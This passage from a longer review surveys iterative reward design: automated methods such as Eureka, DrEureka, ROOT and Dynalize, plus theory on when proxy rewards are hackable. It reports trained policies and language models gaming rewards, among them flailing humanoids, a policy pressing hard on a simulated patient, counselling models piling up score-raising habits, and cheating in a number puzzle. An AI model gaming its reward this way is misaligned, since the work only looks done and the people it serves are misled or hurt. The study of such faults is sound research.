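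Ma and colleagues tested Eureka on 29 simulated tasks with ten kinds of robot. Its reward functions outperformed the benchmarks' expert-written ones on 83% of the tasks, with an average normalized improvement of 52%. These figures use the same score that guided the search, so they show that Eureka is good at raising that score but not how the robots moved.

One example in the paper traces how a reward function for turning an object in a robot hand changed. The first version added the distance between the fingertips and the object to the reward, which would encourage the hand to stay away from it. The revised version rewards closeness instead. It also gives a penalty with a weight of 0.2 to the object's angular speed, s:

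penalty = exp(−5 × (s − 0.5)) when s is above 0.5, and 0 otherwise

This penalty shrinks as the object turns faster, from about 0.12 points per step at a speed of 0.6 to about 0.001 at 1.5. The hand can best avoid it by turning the object slowly or very fast. In theory, very fast turning is an unblocked strategy that the patch created. The example consists only of code, so it is unknown whether a trained hand ever used this loophole.

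### Three sources of feedback

Eureka needs a program that can grade the finished behaviour. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, by researchers at Anthropic and the University of Edinburgh, calls methods with this requirement supervised, and most of the published methods it catalogues are supervised.

Other systems use a vision model, which interprets both images and text, to evaluate the robot's behavior. One of these, RDA, was built on the observation that relying on coarse measures such as success rate produces policies that reach the goal but ignore the rest of the instruction. Its vision model splits the instruction into subtasks and rates video frames of the robot on each one. The reward function with the highest average rating goes on to the next round.

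People can also supply the feedback. In REvolve's original form, they compare pairs of videos, and the program turns their choices into ratings like those of chess players. In the interactive version of *Text2Reward* (2023), a person watches a video of the trained policy, looks at its learning curve, and types a comment without seeing the code. The researchers tested two rounds of comments on a robot arm that had to stack one cube on another, and on a four-legged simulated "ant" that had to lie down. The ant's first policy had not done what the user wanted. The researchers wrote the comments themselves, so this was a favourable test of how well ordinary users could give feedback.

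The source of feedback determines which faults can lead to a patch. A benchmark score reflects only what its formula measures, and a video shows only what the camera captured. A person can object to something nobody thought to measure, but only if they can see it.

### What happened in each round

Most of these papers compare final scores, which don't show whether one correction caused the next fault. Song, Zhou and colleagues (2023) give a fuller record for one task in *Self-Refined Large Language Model as Automated Reward Function Designer*. They asked GPT-4 to write a reward function that would make a simulated ANYmal run forward. A run succeeded if the robot reached 2 metres per second within 0.8 seconds and held that speed until the end of the fifth second, without falling or drifting more than 2 metres sideways.

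| Reward function | Success rate | Fault in the trained behaviour | Next change |
|---|---|---|---|
| First version | 10% | The robot favoured balance over speed | More weight on forward speed, an adjusted penalty on sideways drift and a new penalty on large actions |
| First revision | 90% | Aggressive actions at high speed | Heavier penalties on large actions and drift |
| Second revision | 98% | None reported | None, because the success rate had passed 95% |

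The aggressive running in the second round could be displacement, since extra weight on speed makes violent motion more worthwhile. But GPT-4 had already added a penalty on large actions after the first round, because the measurements included the size of the robot's actions. The next fix increased that penalty. The case resembles the invented hopping robot whose energy penalty was too light, and it ended after one more round.

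The loop continued after the first revision because the success rate was still below 95%. If Song and colleagues had set the threshold at 85%, the loop would have stopped and left the aggressive running uncorrected, even though the same measurements showed the fault.

Seven of Song and colleagues' nine tasks passed the threshold. Two needed no revision and five needed between two and four rounds. The other two, pushing a ball into a hole and walking to a target, used all five permitted rounds and ended at 93% and 85%. On these results, patching usually produces a passing score within a few rounds. Song and colleagues acknowledge that their automatic evaluation cannot capture qualities that are hard to quantify, such as the gait of a four-legged robot, and that a person would often have to step in.

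### DrEureka's safety instruction

A high score in simulation can also come from behaviour that would damage a real robot. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2024) explain in *DrEureka* that a policy often scores higher if it overworks the motors or moves unnaturally, so an automatic search tends to favour reward functions without safety terms such as a torque penalty.

An engineer could add these terms after the search. Ma and colleagues avoided this because someone would have to write the terms by hand, and a term weighted too heavily relative to the rest of the reward function could make the robot overly cautious. Instead, they added a safety instruction to the original request so that the language model would consider stability, smoothness and other desirable qualities while writing the whole reward function. They expected this to balance the terms better.

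The instruction changes which reward functions the model proposes, but the program still picks the one with the highest simulation score. A candidate that leaves out the torque penalty can be chosen if its policy runs faster as a result. The method therefore relies on most candidates containing sensible safety terms.

DrEureka also prepares the policy for differences between the simulator and the real world. It tests the policy from the reward search while varying one physical property at a time, such as friction, to find the range in which the policy still works. The language model then chooses which properties to vary during a final round of training, and by how much.

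A real four-legged Unitree Go1 ran 34% faster and travelled 20% farther across several terrains with the resulting policies than with policies trained using a human-designed set-up. A robot hand turned a cube nearly four times as often as it did with a human-developed policy, and a Go1 balanced on a yoga ball for minutes. The set-ups compared differ in both the reward function and the physical variation, so the results do not isolate the effect of the safety instruction. Ma and colleagues report that, in separate tests, every component was essential for producing effective, safety-conscious reward functions.

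### Six methods under the same conditions

New methods usually come with their own tasks, language model and training budget, so published results are hard to compare. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* rebuilds 14 published methods in one framework and compares six of them. Claude Opus 5 wrote every reward function. Every method except CARD trained 40 policies per search, in five rounds of eight candidates.

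| Method | How it searches | What ranks the candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Eureka | Revises the best candidate from the last round | Benchmark |
| REvolve | Breeds several separate groups of reward functions | Benchmark, in place of the original human choices |
| RF-Agent | Grows a tree of revisions and can return to earlier branches | Benchmark |
| R* | Swaps terms between reward functions and refits their numbers | Benchmark |
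| CARD | Writes one candidate per round and can reject it before training | Nothing, since each round has only one |
| RDA | Revises the best candidate from the last round | A vision model's rating |

The 21 tasks came from four collections. MuJoCo has simple simulated bodies, and Meta-World has a robot arm that opens drawers and moves objects. In Assistax, an arm helps a patient with tasks such as eating and scratching an itch. The tasks from HumanoidBench were walking and crawling.

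REvolve performed best in every collection except HumanoidBench, where RDA beat it. None of the other methods was consistently better than another. CARD did worse, but by less than one might expect given that it used about a tenth of the training.

The researchers then tested 30 individual design choices on nine tasks, adding them to Eureka, RDA and CARD wherever they applied. Four clearly helped:

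- judging the policy from the point in training when it earned the most under its own reward function
- giving the language model a summary of the feedback
- ranking candidates by task success
- showing the language model the last four turns of its work

The other 26 had small or uncertain effects. They include giving the model the simulator's source code and reporting each reward term separately, which are both central parts of Eureka. With five runs per task in each condition, the experiment could easily have missed modest benefits. Still, these results are a reason to doubt explanations of why a particular loop works when the only evidence is that the whole system scored well.

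The researchers also built two methods by adding a few simple choices to RDA. One ranks candidates by the benchmark and the other by a vision model, and they came first and second overall.

### Why later rounds add less

Scores improved less with each extra round of revision. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* suggests this happens because most of the reward functions are weighted sums, and later rounds mainly adjust the weights. In one Eureka run on a button-pressing task, the first eight candidates produced success rates from 0% to 89%. The language model then revised the best of them, so the largest choice was the one among the first-round candidates.

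The researchers also measured how far each round's best reward function was from the reference reward. Their measure ignores potential-based shaping, which cannot change the best policy. A distance of 0 means the two functions have the same best policies, and unrelated functions are about 0.7 apart. On Meta-World, most methods started at about 0.2 and stayed near that value. Between the first and last rounds, the distance fell significantly in only one of 40 combinations of method and task, and rose in ten. Smaller distances were not associated with higher scores.

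The search therefore found reward functions that trained better policies without getting closer to the reference reward. But the researchers computed the distance on the movements of a competent policy. This measure could miss a loophole, because two functions could look nearly identical on those movements and still reward strange behaviour differently if a competent policy never shows it.

Another test compared generating 16 candidates in one round with spreading the same number over several rounds. The arrangement made little difference on seven of the ten Meta-World tasks. On the other three, which the methods had not already solved, a single round did worst, so feedback from earlier rounds helped. This is some evidence against immediate substitution, because the extra rounds would have brought no gain if each revision only replaced one serious fault with another. The evidence applies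 only to faults that lower the score.

### High scores for the wrong behaviour

Two of the researchers watched 257 clips of trained policies to check what the scores missed. They rated whether each policy completed its task and, for most clips, whether it did so naturally. They knew the study's purpose but not which method had produced each clip.

On HumanoidBench, 9 of the 67 learned policies earned more than 75% of the reference reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. Policies that were supposed to walk or crawl flailed instead. Of the 73 naturalness ratings for the walking and crawling tasks, 70 were the lowest possible, so the raters' modest agreement elsewhere does little to weaken this result.

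The reference reward for walking multiplies scores for upright posture, speed close to 1 metre per second and low control effort, but it does not require the robot to step with alternate legs. To check that strange training runs were not to blame, the researchers wrote two controllers by hand. One hopped while facing backwards and the other rocked in place. Both earned about as much as the learned policies, so the fault was in the reference reward.

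A policy for scratching an itch also scored above 75% of its reference reward, but its fault was more serious. At one point it pressed on the simulated patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms and enough to cause a real person severe pain. The reference reward includes contact force but is summed over 1,000 steps, so a brief spike in force probably lowers the total very little. The policy scored poorly on Assistax's separate reward based on human preferences, but the search did not use that reward.

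Watching a video would not reliably have caught the problem. Human ratings of task completion had a correlation of 0.78 with the benchmark on Meta-World, but only 0.36 on Assistax. Raters tended to be too generous on Assistax because an arm can look well placed when the camera is too far away to show whether the tool is touching the patient.

The vision model's ratings of high-scoring policies differed from the benchmark by an average of about 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1, almost double its error on weaker policies. The human raters' error stayed near 0.23 for both. The vision model is therefore least useful late in a search, when the task is to choose between good policies.

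In this small study, the raters gave 75 clips a high completion rating across all the tasks and judged 11 of those (15%) very unnatural. The findings therefore do not mean that high scores are usually misleading. The problem was worst in tasks that involved a whole humanoid body or contact with a person.

### Settling on the score and settling on the behaviour

An automatic loop's score has settled when further rounds no longer raise it, or when it passes a threshold. This can happen while the trained robot still doesn't do what people want. If the score is high and the behaviour is wrong, nothing in the feedback triggers a patch, so the fault remains however many rounds follow.

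Cassie's second reward function taught the robot to stand still. If an automatic loop had used that function as its benchmark score, standing still would have looked like a perfect result and the search would have ended there.

An automatic search that stops after a few rounds is therefore poor evidence that no unwanted behaviours remain, because it may have stopped at one that the score does not penalise. The search also selects for such behaviours, because it trains many policies and keeps the one that scores highest, even if it does so by exploiting a flaw. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* predicts that stronger methods will widen the gap between score and naturalness unless naturalness becomes part of the feedback. The researchers have not tested this prediction.

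### Keeping earlier improvements

Some revisions even lower the score. In Eureka, each round starts from the best candidate of the previous round, even if an earlier round produced a better one. The program still returns the best reward function from the whole search, but one bad round can leave the following rounds building on a worse reward function.

In *MLREF*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that Eureka's score fell sharply after a strong first round on a task in which two robot hands throw and catch an object. Its average score over 17 tasks rose early and then levelled off.

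MLREF stores the reward terms separately instead of rewriting the whole function. In each round, the language model can add, delete, modify or replace individual terms. The program discards any version that scores too far below the best earlier result and merges the terms from the rest. If every version fails, the program restores the previous collection of terms and gives the language model a description of what went wrong. This reduces the risk that a careless rewrite will remove a useful term, such as the waist penalty Bora deleted, which had been preventing an unseen fault.

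With a similar training budget, MLREF's average score was 25.2% higher than the best competing method's on the tasks Liu and colleagues class as locomotion, and 6.6% higher on manipulation tasks. However, it came first on only four of the seven locomotion tasks and two of the ten manipulation tasks, and on one robot-hand task it scored 11.75 to Eureka's 17.11.

In a further test on three tasks, Liu and colleagues removed or replaced parts of the system. Performance fell to 73% of the full system's without the store of terms, to 53% without the step in which the language model analyses the task and earlier results, and to 41% with an older language model, GPT-4o. There is less evidence that the rollback helps, because they did not remove it separately. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, a similar choice, always revising the best reward function found so far, was not among the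 four choices that clearly helped.

MLREF could also give safety terms too little weight. It sets each term's weight partly by how closely the term's value rises and falls with the task score during training. If a robot must work its motors harder to score better, its torque penalty grows as its performance improves. MLREF would then tend to give that penalty a low weight or drop it, unless the language model's recommendation to keep it was strong enough. Rolling back to the highest-scoring version would not restore the penalty.

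Some apparent setbacks may come from judging a reward function too early. In *RHYVE*, Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) copied partly trained policies and briefly trained each copy on a different reward function to rank the reward functions. The rankings were unreliable while the policies were weak, and the best reward function could change as the policies improved. On a cabinet-opening task, training first on a reward with frequent guidance and then on one closer to the real goal gave an average final success of 0.16, compared with 0.02 for using the second reward throughout, though results varied widely between runs.

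### Diagnosing a failed reward function

A loop could also look for signs that a policy is collecting reward without doing its task. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested this mainly in small grid worlds, where an agent has to find a key, open a door and reach a goal. One generated reward function gave 0.02 points for every step forward, and the agent learned to walk in circles and reached the goal only about 5% of the time.

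The program trains a policy for 500 episodes and then applies simple rules. If the average reward is above 0.5 but the success rate is below 20%, it warns the language model of possible reward hacking, in which the agent exploits the reward function. If the average reward is below 0.1 and the success rate is below 10%, it warns that the reward may be too weak. The language model can revise the function up to three times.

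The table gives success rates on two of the tasks, averaged over about ten runs.

| What the language model received | Key and door | Corridor with a key |
|---|---|---|
| No language model, only the reward for reaching the goal | 2.3% | 11.7% |
| The task, with one attempt | 58.3% | 31.2% |
| Several attempts, with results as numbers | 68.6% | 11.5% |
| Several attempts, with numbers and a general list of common faults | 87.6% | 70.7% |
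| Several attempts, with numbers, the list and specific warnings | 97.6% | 86.7% |

The general list accounts for much of the improvement. The specific warnings may add something, but the differences between the last two rows could be due to chance. Wang and colleagues then gave three language models the list and a full description of the interface before their first attempts, and compared those attempts with later revisions on both tasks. The average change ranged from a loss of 5.6 percentage points to a gain of 15.7, and none of the six comparisons was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Most of the improvement may come from telling the model about likely faults in advance, which is also the idea behind DrEureka's safety instruction.

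The warnings also caused harm in HalfCheetah and Hopper, two simulated running tasks. These tasks have no definition of success, so the program recorded a success rate of zero however well the robot ran. It reported reward hacking in every round, and the language model patched this nonexistent fault by removing useful terms. Wang and colleagues replaced the rule with one that tracked whether reward was rising or falling, which stopped the false alarms but did not reliably improve the running. Hopper did best when they trained it for longer on its original reward.

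This kind of diagnosis requires an accurate, independent measure of success. In the grid world, success meant reaching the goal, so the program could detect that an agent was walking in circles. The flailing humanoids would pass the same check if success were measured by the reference reward, because their reward and their measured success would both be high.

### Checking for the behaviour the user asked for

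The most direct remedy is to compare the trained behaviour with what the user described. *ROOT* (Sadikoglu, Taparia and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a four-legged robot that should trot, moving diagonally opposite legs together. The robot could instead earn a high reward for forward motion by pulling itself along with its front legs and dragging the hind ones.

ROOT uses a vision model to describe how each trained policy's behaviour differs from the request, based on videos from several angles. It stores this description in a tree, together with the reward function, the training measurements and the change that the revision was meant to test. One instance of the language model proposes the next revision, a second criticises it, and a third makes the decision. They can return to an earlier reward function if later changes made the behaviour worse.

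Their instructions require the language model to start from a different reward function or change the structure of the reward if at least two revisions of the same function have brought no improvement. This guards against a long series of small patches to a design that cannot work. The instructions also tell the model to trust measurements of speed and survival over the video description when the two conflict.

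Sadikoglu and colleagues compared ROOT with five other methods on seven simulated tasks. A panel of three other vision models rated how well the selected policies matched the requests. ROOT averaged 4.14 out of 5, and the best competitor averaged 3.56. ROOT tied with Eureka and CARD at 4.67 on trotting, but its advantage was larger on less common gaits. When people compared videos of three such gaits and had a preference, they chose ROOT 51% to 63% of the time, and the lower end of that range is no better than chance.

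For those three gaits, they also measured how accurately the robot's feet followed the requested pattern, with and without parts of the system.

| Version | Crab-like crawl | Spider-like creep | Canter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 47.7% | 35.5% | 70.5% |
| Without the history of earlier attempts | 3.0% | 9.6% | 19.6% |
| Without the history or the video feedback | 1.0% | 3.4% | 1.4% |

Most of the loss came from removing the history. The effect is large, but luck in the search may explain part of it, because the reported variation comes from repeated tests of a selected policy, not from repeated searches. Sadikoglu and colleagues did not test a version with history but no video, so it is unclear how much the video adds to the full system.

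Ratings from video were unreliable in this study too. A competing method called LAPP received 3.94 out of 5 for a trot whose measured accuracy was 0%. That measure combines foot contacts with survival, speed and smoothness, so a zero does not necessarily mean that every step was wrong. But if the rating had been the only feedback, there would have been little reason to revise the reward.

ROOT's trotting policy also worked on a real Unitree Go2. Over seven or eight trials per controller, it kept the diagonal pattern and had a steadier rhythm than either the manufacturer's controller or a policy trained on a hand-written reward. On average, the manufacturer's controller kept the diagonal legs more closely synchronized.

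## A penalty sequence recorded step by step in language-model training

A fuller record of penalty patching comes from language-model training. Unlike the accounts of walking robots, it shows when each penalty was added and how often the penalized behaviour occurred afterwards. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) describes training language models for two tasks, replying to patients as a counsellor and writing short stories. No formula defines a good answer in either task, so the training used a reward model, a network trained to predict which of two responses people would prefer. Psychologists' judgements shaped the counselling reward model. Training against a reward model's score for long enough tends to produce habits that raise the score without improving the response.

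### How Dynalize adds and removes penalties

Their method, Dynalize, subtracts a fixed amount for each listed habit that a response shows:

training reward = preference score − 0.5 × (number of active penalties the response triggers)

A large language model, the proposer, writes the penalties while training continues. Every five training steps, it reads 32 recent responses, their preference scores and the current list of penalties. It looks for habits that make the higher-scoring responses worse, and must find examples from at least two prompts. A further check discards any proposal that overlaps with an active penalty, and at most one new penalty is added each time. A smaller model then checks every response against the whole list.

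The program removes a penalty once none of the sampled responses triggers it. This keeps the list of penalties short, but a habit may be absent because the penalty is working. The waist rotation, for example, returned when Bora deleted a term that seemed useless. A habit may also be absent by chance. Each training step uses 512 responses, and a habit that appears in one response in 500 would be missing from about a third of such batches.

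Those 512 replies consist of 16 for each of 32 prompts, and training favours replies that score above the average for their prompt. If all 16 trigger a penalty, they lose the same amount and the penalty has no effect. Training can therefore reduce a habit only when at least one reply to a prompt avoids it.

### Results with and without the penalties

Baldo and colleagues compared Dynalize with training on the preference score alone and tested both on outside benchmarks. For counselling, a language model played patients based on 50 profiles and rated the conversations from 1 to 6. Story ratings ran from 0 to 100.

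| Measure | Without penalties | With Dynalize |
|---|---|---|
| Counselling benchmark, best point in training | 3.69 | 3.92 |
| Counselling benchmark, average late in training | 3.39 | 3.84 |
| Counselling preference score, late in training | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Story benchmark, best point in training | 58.9 | 62.1 |
| Story benchmark, average late in training | 56.0 | 60.8 |
| Story preference score, late in training | 12.19 | 10.93 |

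Without penalties, the preference score kept rising while the benchmark scores fell. Dynalize scored higher on both benchmarks, although its scores also fell from their peaks, to 3.80 and 60.5 at the last step. These are single training runs, so some of the gap may be due to chance. The proposer was also the benchmark judge, which could have favoured Dynalize, but two other judges rated the same counselling conversations and ranked the methods in the same order.

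The counselling policy achieved this with an average preference score only 0.08 points lower, while a single penalty subtracts 0.5. In terms of the penalty inequality, the bad habits seem to have scored only slightly higher than better replies, so a moderate penalty was enough to reverse the order.

### Twenty penalties in 200 steps

The counselling run produced 20 penalties and the story run 15. The dates in the paper's appendix show whether new ones became rarer.

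| Training steps | New counselling penalties | New story penalties |
|---|---|---|
| 1–50 | 6 | 6 |
| 51–100 | 5 | 5 |
| 101–150 | 3 | 2 |
| 151–200 | 6 | 2 |

New story penalties became less frequent, but new counselling penalties did not. No counselling penalty was added between steps 117 and 152, so anyone who stopped at step 150 could reasonably have thought the list had stopped growing, but six more followed in the next 36 steps.

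However, most of those late penalties were for rare habits. Five of the six habits, including heavy use of dashes and needless reassurance that an exercise would be no burden, disappeared from the replies within a few steps, and the program retired their penalties. Counting new penalties therefore makes the end of the run look worse than it was.

Common habits were harder to remove. They included telling patients what they had realized before the patients said it, asking several questions at once, and opening with filler such as "Okay, so". All three became much less frequent after the proposer penalized them, but they persisted at low rates until the end. Their penalties stayed active, so the list of penalties tended to grow. The paper does not explain why the habits persisted. In some conversations they may have raised the preference score by more than 0.5 points, or the judge may have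 flagged harmless replies.

Only one penalty officially returned, the one for excessive length in the story run. The proposer introduced it at step 25 and again, in different words, at step 45. Between those steps it penalized long stories that repeat their plot, and at step 50 it penalized endings that go on too long, so four penalties in 25 steps targeted much the same fault.

The counselling list has a similar cluster, even though the program was supposed to reject overlapping penalties. Five of the 20 concern explanations that the patient had not asked for:

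- the science behind a simple activity (step 25)
- the clinical reason for suggesting a tool (step 57)
- why a symptom matters (step 102)
- how a technique works (step 162)
- a long account of a technique before proposing it (step 177)

This looks very much like Armstrong's robot breaking vases of one colour after another. But it could also be a single habit that the proposer kept describing too narrowly, and the dates alone aren't enough to determine which.

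### Did the penalties cause the later habits?

The steady addition of new penalties is weak evidence of displacement. Dynalize can add only one penalty every five steps, so listing all 20 habits would have taken about 100 steps even if they had all been present from the beginning. The proposer also has instructions to skip anything already on the list, so it would move on to lesser faults anyway.

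A better test is to look for the same habits in a policy trained without penalties. Baldo and colleagues checked the two final counselling policies' replies to 1,000 new conversations against all 20 criteria. The policy trained without penalties triggered more than four criteria per reply on average, compared with fewer than two for the Dynalize policy, and over 90% of its replies triggered at least one. This overlap is stronger evidence because the proposer had drawn up the criteria by watching the Dynalize policy.

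Much of the list therefore looks like unmasking, but the number of criteria per reply also almost tripled during penalty-free training. Roughly one and a half per reply must have been there at the start, and the preference score encouraged the rest. For example, the share of replies that opened with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60%. Under Dynalize it rose in the same way until a penalty covered it. More training on the same flawed score was enough to produce this habit, which was neither hidden at the start nor caused by an earlier patch.

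In another run, the policy held conversations of up to four replies with a simulated patient. The proposer wrote 13 penalties, several of them for habits seen before, such as stacked questions. These habits appeared after a different sequence of penalties, which is hard to explain if each penalty created the next fault.

This doesn't rule out displacement for particular habits. The averages could hide a few that were more common with penalties than without. Measuring at the end could also miss displacement, because by then Dynalize had penalized every habit on the list and may have suppressed one that an earlier penalty had encouraged.

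A further experiment gives slight evidence of displacement. Baldo and colleagues tried to repair the reward model by adding about 15,000 pairs of replies to its training data, each pairing a good reply that triggered no penalty with one that triggered at least one. When they trained a policy on the repaired model alone, the benchmark score still fell. With Dynalize, the proposer found 15 habits. The paper calls them mostly different from the old ones, although at least six closely resemble old ones. One that does look new is ending a conversation with a curt fragment such as "Night." Many of the old criteria punished wordiness, so the new pairs may have taught the reward model to favour very short replies. Nobody checked whether the original reward model also encouraged them.

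### Matched runs with and without one penalty

Separating the two causes would take a more controlled experiment. The researchers would save the policy just before adding a penalty, then train several copies with the penalty and several without, keeping everything else the same. They would then count every habit in each copy's own replies. If lectures about symptoms increased only in the copies penalized for lectures about techniques, the increase would be displacement. If they increased equally in both groups, the penalty did not cause the increase.

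In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) ran a simple version of this experiment. They trained a small language model on a preference score with a length penalty of 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens (words or parts of words). They ran each setting with four random seeds.

| Penalty per 100 tokens | Average length in tokens | Average stated confidence | Trivia questions answered correctly | Multiple-choice questions answered correctly |
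|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 204 | 0.80 | 56% | 61% |
| 4 | 188 | 0.82 | 52% | 61% |
| 8 | 170 | 0.84 | 41% | 62% |

The penalty shortened the replies, but it also made the model more confident and less accurate on trivia. Training without the penalty left confidence and trivia accuracy about where they had started, so the penalty caused the change. This is displacement, though the shift in confidence was small and the trivia results varied widely between runs. The displacement was selective, since multiple-choice accuracy held up and the model's tendency to give way when a user objects did not change significantly. The model may have become more confident because dropping words of caution shortens a reply and also makes it sound surer.

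Lamparth and colleagues also prove that no score calculated on a fixed set of existing replies can always distinguish a successful correction from a substitution, because the new fault may appear only in the retrained policy's replies. They found that none of 30 published works on correcting such biases reported enough to rule out substitution.

How much cheating a penalty covers also seems to matter. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026), Ward, Hu and colleagues penalized the one form of cheating their detector recognized in a number puzzle. Another form appeared in about 26% of attempts, though they had deliberately chosen a setting where this happens. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), which introduced the puzzle, penalties for detected cheating reduced it to below 20% while honest performance kept improving.

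### Penalties without a reward for the task

Dynalize kept the preference score as its main reward throughout. Li and Shi (2026), in *RLVP*, tested training with only a penalty. They trained a language model to write mathematical proofs in Lean, software that checks each step. In one version, the model lost reward for every step that Lean rejected and gained nothing for valid steps or finished proofs. Its success rate fell to essentially zero in all three runs, because the easiest way to avoid errors is not to attempt the proof.

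This is a clear case of over-penalization, and it follows almost directly from the reward. A robot that received only penalties for torque and jerky motion would have no reason to walk either. When credit for progress was added to the proof penalty, two of three runs still collapsed and the third reached perfect success. Three versions with credit and no penalty did not collapse in any run. Li and Shi caution that results varied a lot with a model of this size, so the pattern is more reliable than the exact figures.

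Penalties worked much better alongside a reward for the outcome. On command-line tasks, a smaller model trained this way made 0.66 harmful moves per attempt, compared with 3.71 for one trained on the outcome alone. It also took about 13 productive actions per attempt instead of 4, so it wasn't avoiding harm simply by doing less. But both models solved only about a tenth of the tasks, so this gives little evidence about whether the penalties would interfere with a model that usually succeeds.

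A poorly chosen rule can still lead to inaction. In simulated airline customer service, Li and Shi tried generic procedural rules, such as confirming before acting, that had little to do with whether the customer got the right help. The model learned to follow them by avoiding risky actions altogether.

### What carries over to robots

The comparison with a penalty-free run also applies directly to robots, where it should be easier to make. Simulators record contacts, torques and joint angles exactly, so an engineer who suspects that a penalty on hopping caused foot-dragging can check for the dragging in that data, without a language model to judge whether it is present.

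Here too, the number of patches doesn't show whether patching caused new faults. Engineers usually fix the most obvious fault first, so a robot that starts with six faults may need six rounds of patching even if no patch causes a new one.

The number of penalties does not carry over to legged robots, because a robot has a fixed body and a limited set of useful gaits, while a counselling policy can pad a reply in endless ways. Robot penalties also usually act on continuous quantities, so using slightly less torque reduces the penalty slightly. Dynalize's penalties are all or nothing, so a reply that falls just outside a description avoids the whole 0.5-point penalty. That makes near-repeats like the five kinds of lecture more likely in text than under a torque penalty. However, a small change can also avoid the whole penalty in robotics when the penalty has a sharp threshold, such as Rudin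 and colleagues' speed limit for stalling.

The faults also have different sources. The counselling model could already hold a reasonable conversation, and further training on a flawed preference score made it worse as its bad habits became more common. A walking robot usually starts with no skill, so some of its early faults disappear with more training.

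## Why a reward that has settled can fail again

In the robot projects described so far, each reward that settled did so for one robot, one simulator and one amount of training. Recurrence after widening is the prediction that such a reward can fail again later, when an engineer keeps the reward function and changes something else.

### Four ways to widen the policy space

| What the engineer changes | Example | How an unwanted behaviour can become the best one |
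|---|---|---|
| Training, network or algorithm | Training for ten times as long | Training finds a high-scoring behaviour that it used to miss |
| Terrain or tasks | Adding slippery ground or stairs | Familiar behaviours earn different amounts, and new ones become useful |
| Simulator or robot | New simulated motors, or longer legs | The same motion earns a different reward |
| Freedom of action | Letting the policy control the waist | The robot can do things that no reward term covers |

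Arbital's argument is about behaviours that were previously unavailable, like knee-walking in the invented example of the trotting robot. But new terrain can make a settled reward fail again without adding any behaviour. After the three specific penalties, trotting scored 8 and foot-dragging 6.5. If slippery ground lowers trotting's score by 2 points and leaves foot-dragging's unchanged, foot-dragging scores half a point more. The robot then returns to a fault that the engineer thought was fixed, and increasing the existing penalty would remove it again.

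### Rewards that no search can exploit

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) asked when it is safe to optimize a proxy, a reward function that stands in for what the designer wants. They call a proxy and a true reward hackable on a set of policies if the set contains two policies that the proxy and the true reward rank in opposite orders. If the set contains no such pair, raising the proxy cannot lower the true reward.

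Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at 1 point. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable because it scores cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms, by 1 point to 0, while the owner prefers the two rooms. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom is unhackable on the eight possible choices of rooms. If one choice beats another on this proxy, it leads by at least 1 point, and the uncounted kitchen can at most cancel that lead.

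This changes if the robot can choose at random. Suppose it always cleans the kitchen, cleans the bedroom nine times out of ten, and never cleans the attic. On average, this policy earns 0.9 points from the two-room proxy and 1.9 from the owner. Switching to cleaning only the attic raises the proxy score to 1 but lowers the owner's value to 1. The proxy was safe on the original eight policies, but adding this random one makes it hackable.

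Skalse and colleagues proved that this is generally true. A policy's expected return is a sum of how often it takes each action in each state, weighted by the reward function. When policies can randomize, training can adjust those frequencies slightly in any direction. Unless the two reward functions rank every policy identically, or one of them is constant, some small adjustment will raise one return and lower the other. They also showed that this holds even among only policies that score close to the maximum, or only policies that rarely randomize, because both sets still leave room for small adjustments.

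For a finite set of policies, however, every true reward has an unhackable proxy that is not constant on the set and does not rank the policies exactly as the true reward does. The proof gradually changes the true reward towards one that reverses some preference. Two policies must tie before they can swap ranks, and the reward function at that tie is an unhackable proxy. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) makes a small correction by showing that the theorem fails if the policies' action frequencies all lie on a single line.

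An engineer has watched only a finite set of behaviours. A patched reward may be unhackable on that set and become hackable when training finds one more. Muslimani and colleagues' agreement score has the same weakness. The theorem also establishes only that a safe proxy exists, which is no reason to think that patching will find it.

### How strict the definition is

Under Skalse and colleagues' definition, one misranked pair of policies makes a proxy hackable, even if the two policies are almost equally good or no search would ever find them. They point out that a dishwashing agent is very unlikely to solve climate change while learning to wash dishes. A policy that did so would still make the dishwashing reward hackable, because it has a low proxy reward and a high true one. They call their definition "arguably too strict" and stress that a hackable proxy may never be hacked in practice.

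*Correlated Proxies* (2024) argues that a good definition of hacking should count only behaviour whose true reward falls below a threshold. By that standard, a robot that walks well after training on an imperfect reward is not hacking. The proofs also assume a finite number of states and actions, while a robot's joint angles are continuous. So the theorem rules out a general guarantee for patched rewards, but it does not predict how often they will fail.

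Changing the simulator raises the same problem. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* keeps the reward fixed and compares two models of how the world responds to actions, such as a simulator and reality. On large sets of policies, the two models will almost always rank some pair of policies in opposite orders unless they agree on the whole ranking. Here, a safe imperfect simulator is not guaranteed to exist even for a finite set. An engineer who has checked ten gaits in one simulator therefore cannot assume that their ranking will hold in another. The paper's definition of exploitability is as strict as the one for rewards, since it also counts tiny reversals.

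### When a reward leaves something out

The theorem about hackable pairs does not show how much harm a flawed proxy does. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) used a model to work this out for one common flaw, a reward that omits some of the things its designer values.

In the model, the state of the world has several attributes, and the person always prefers more of each, but a shared limit prevents all of them from being high at once. The person gives the robot a proxy that counts only some of the attributes, and the robot steadily changes the world to raise the proxy.

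Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a system that recommends online content. The designers value advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being equally, but the proxy counts only revenue and engagement. The squares of the four attributes can add up to at most 100. Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1, diversity and well-being start at 7, and no attribute can fall below zero.

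| Stage | Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy total | True total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Partly optimized | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
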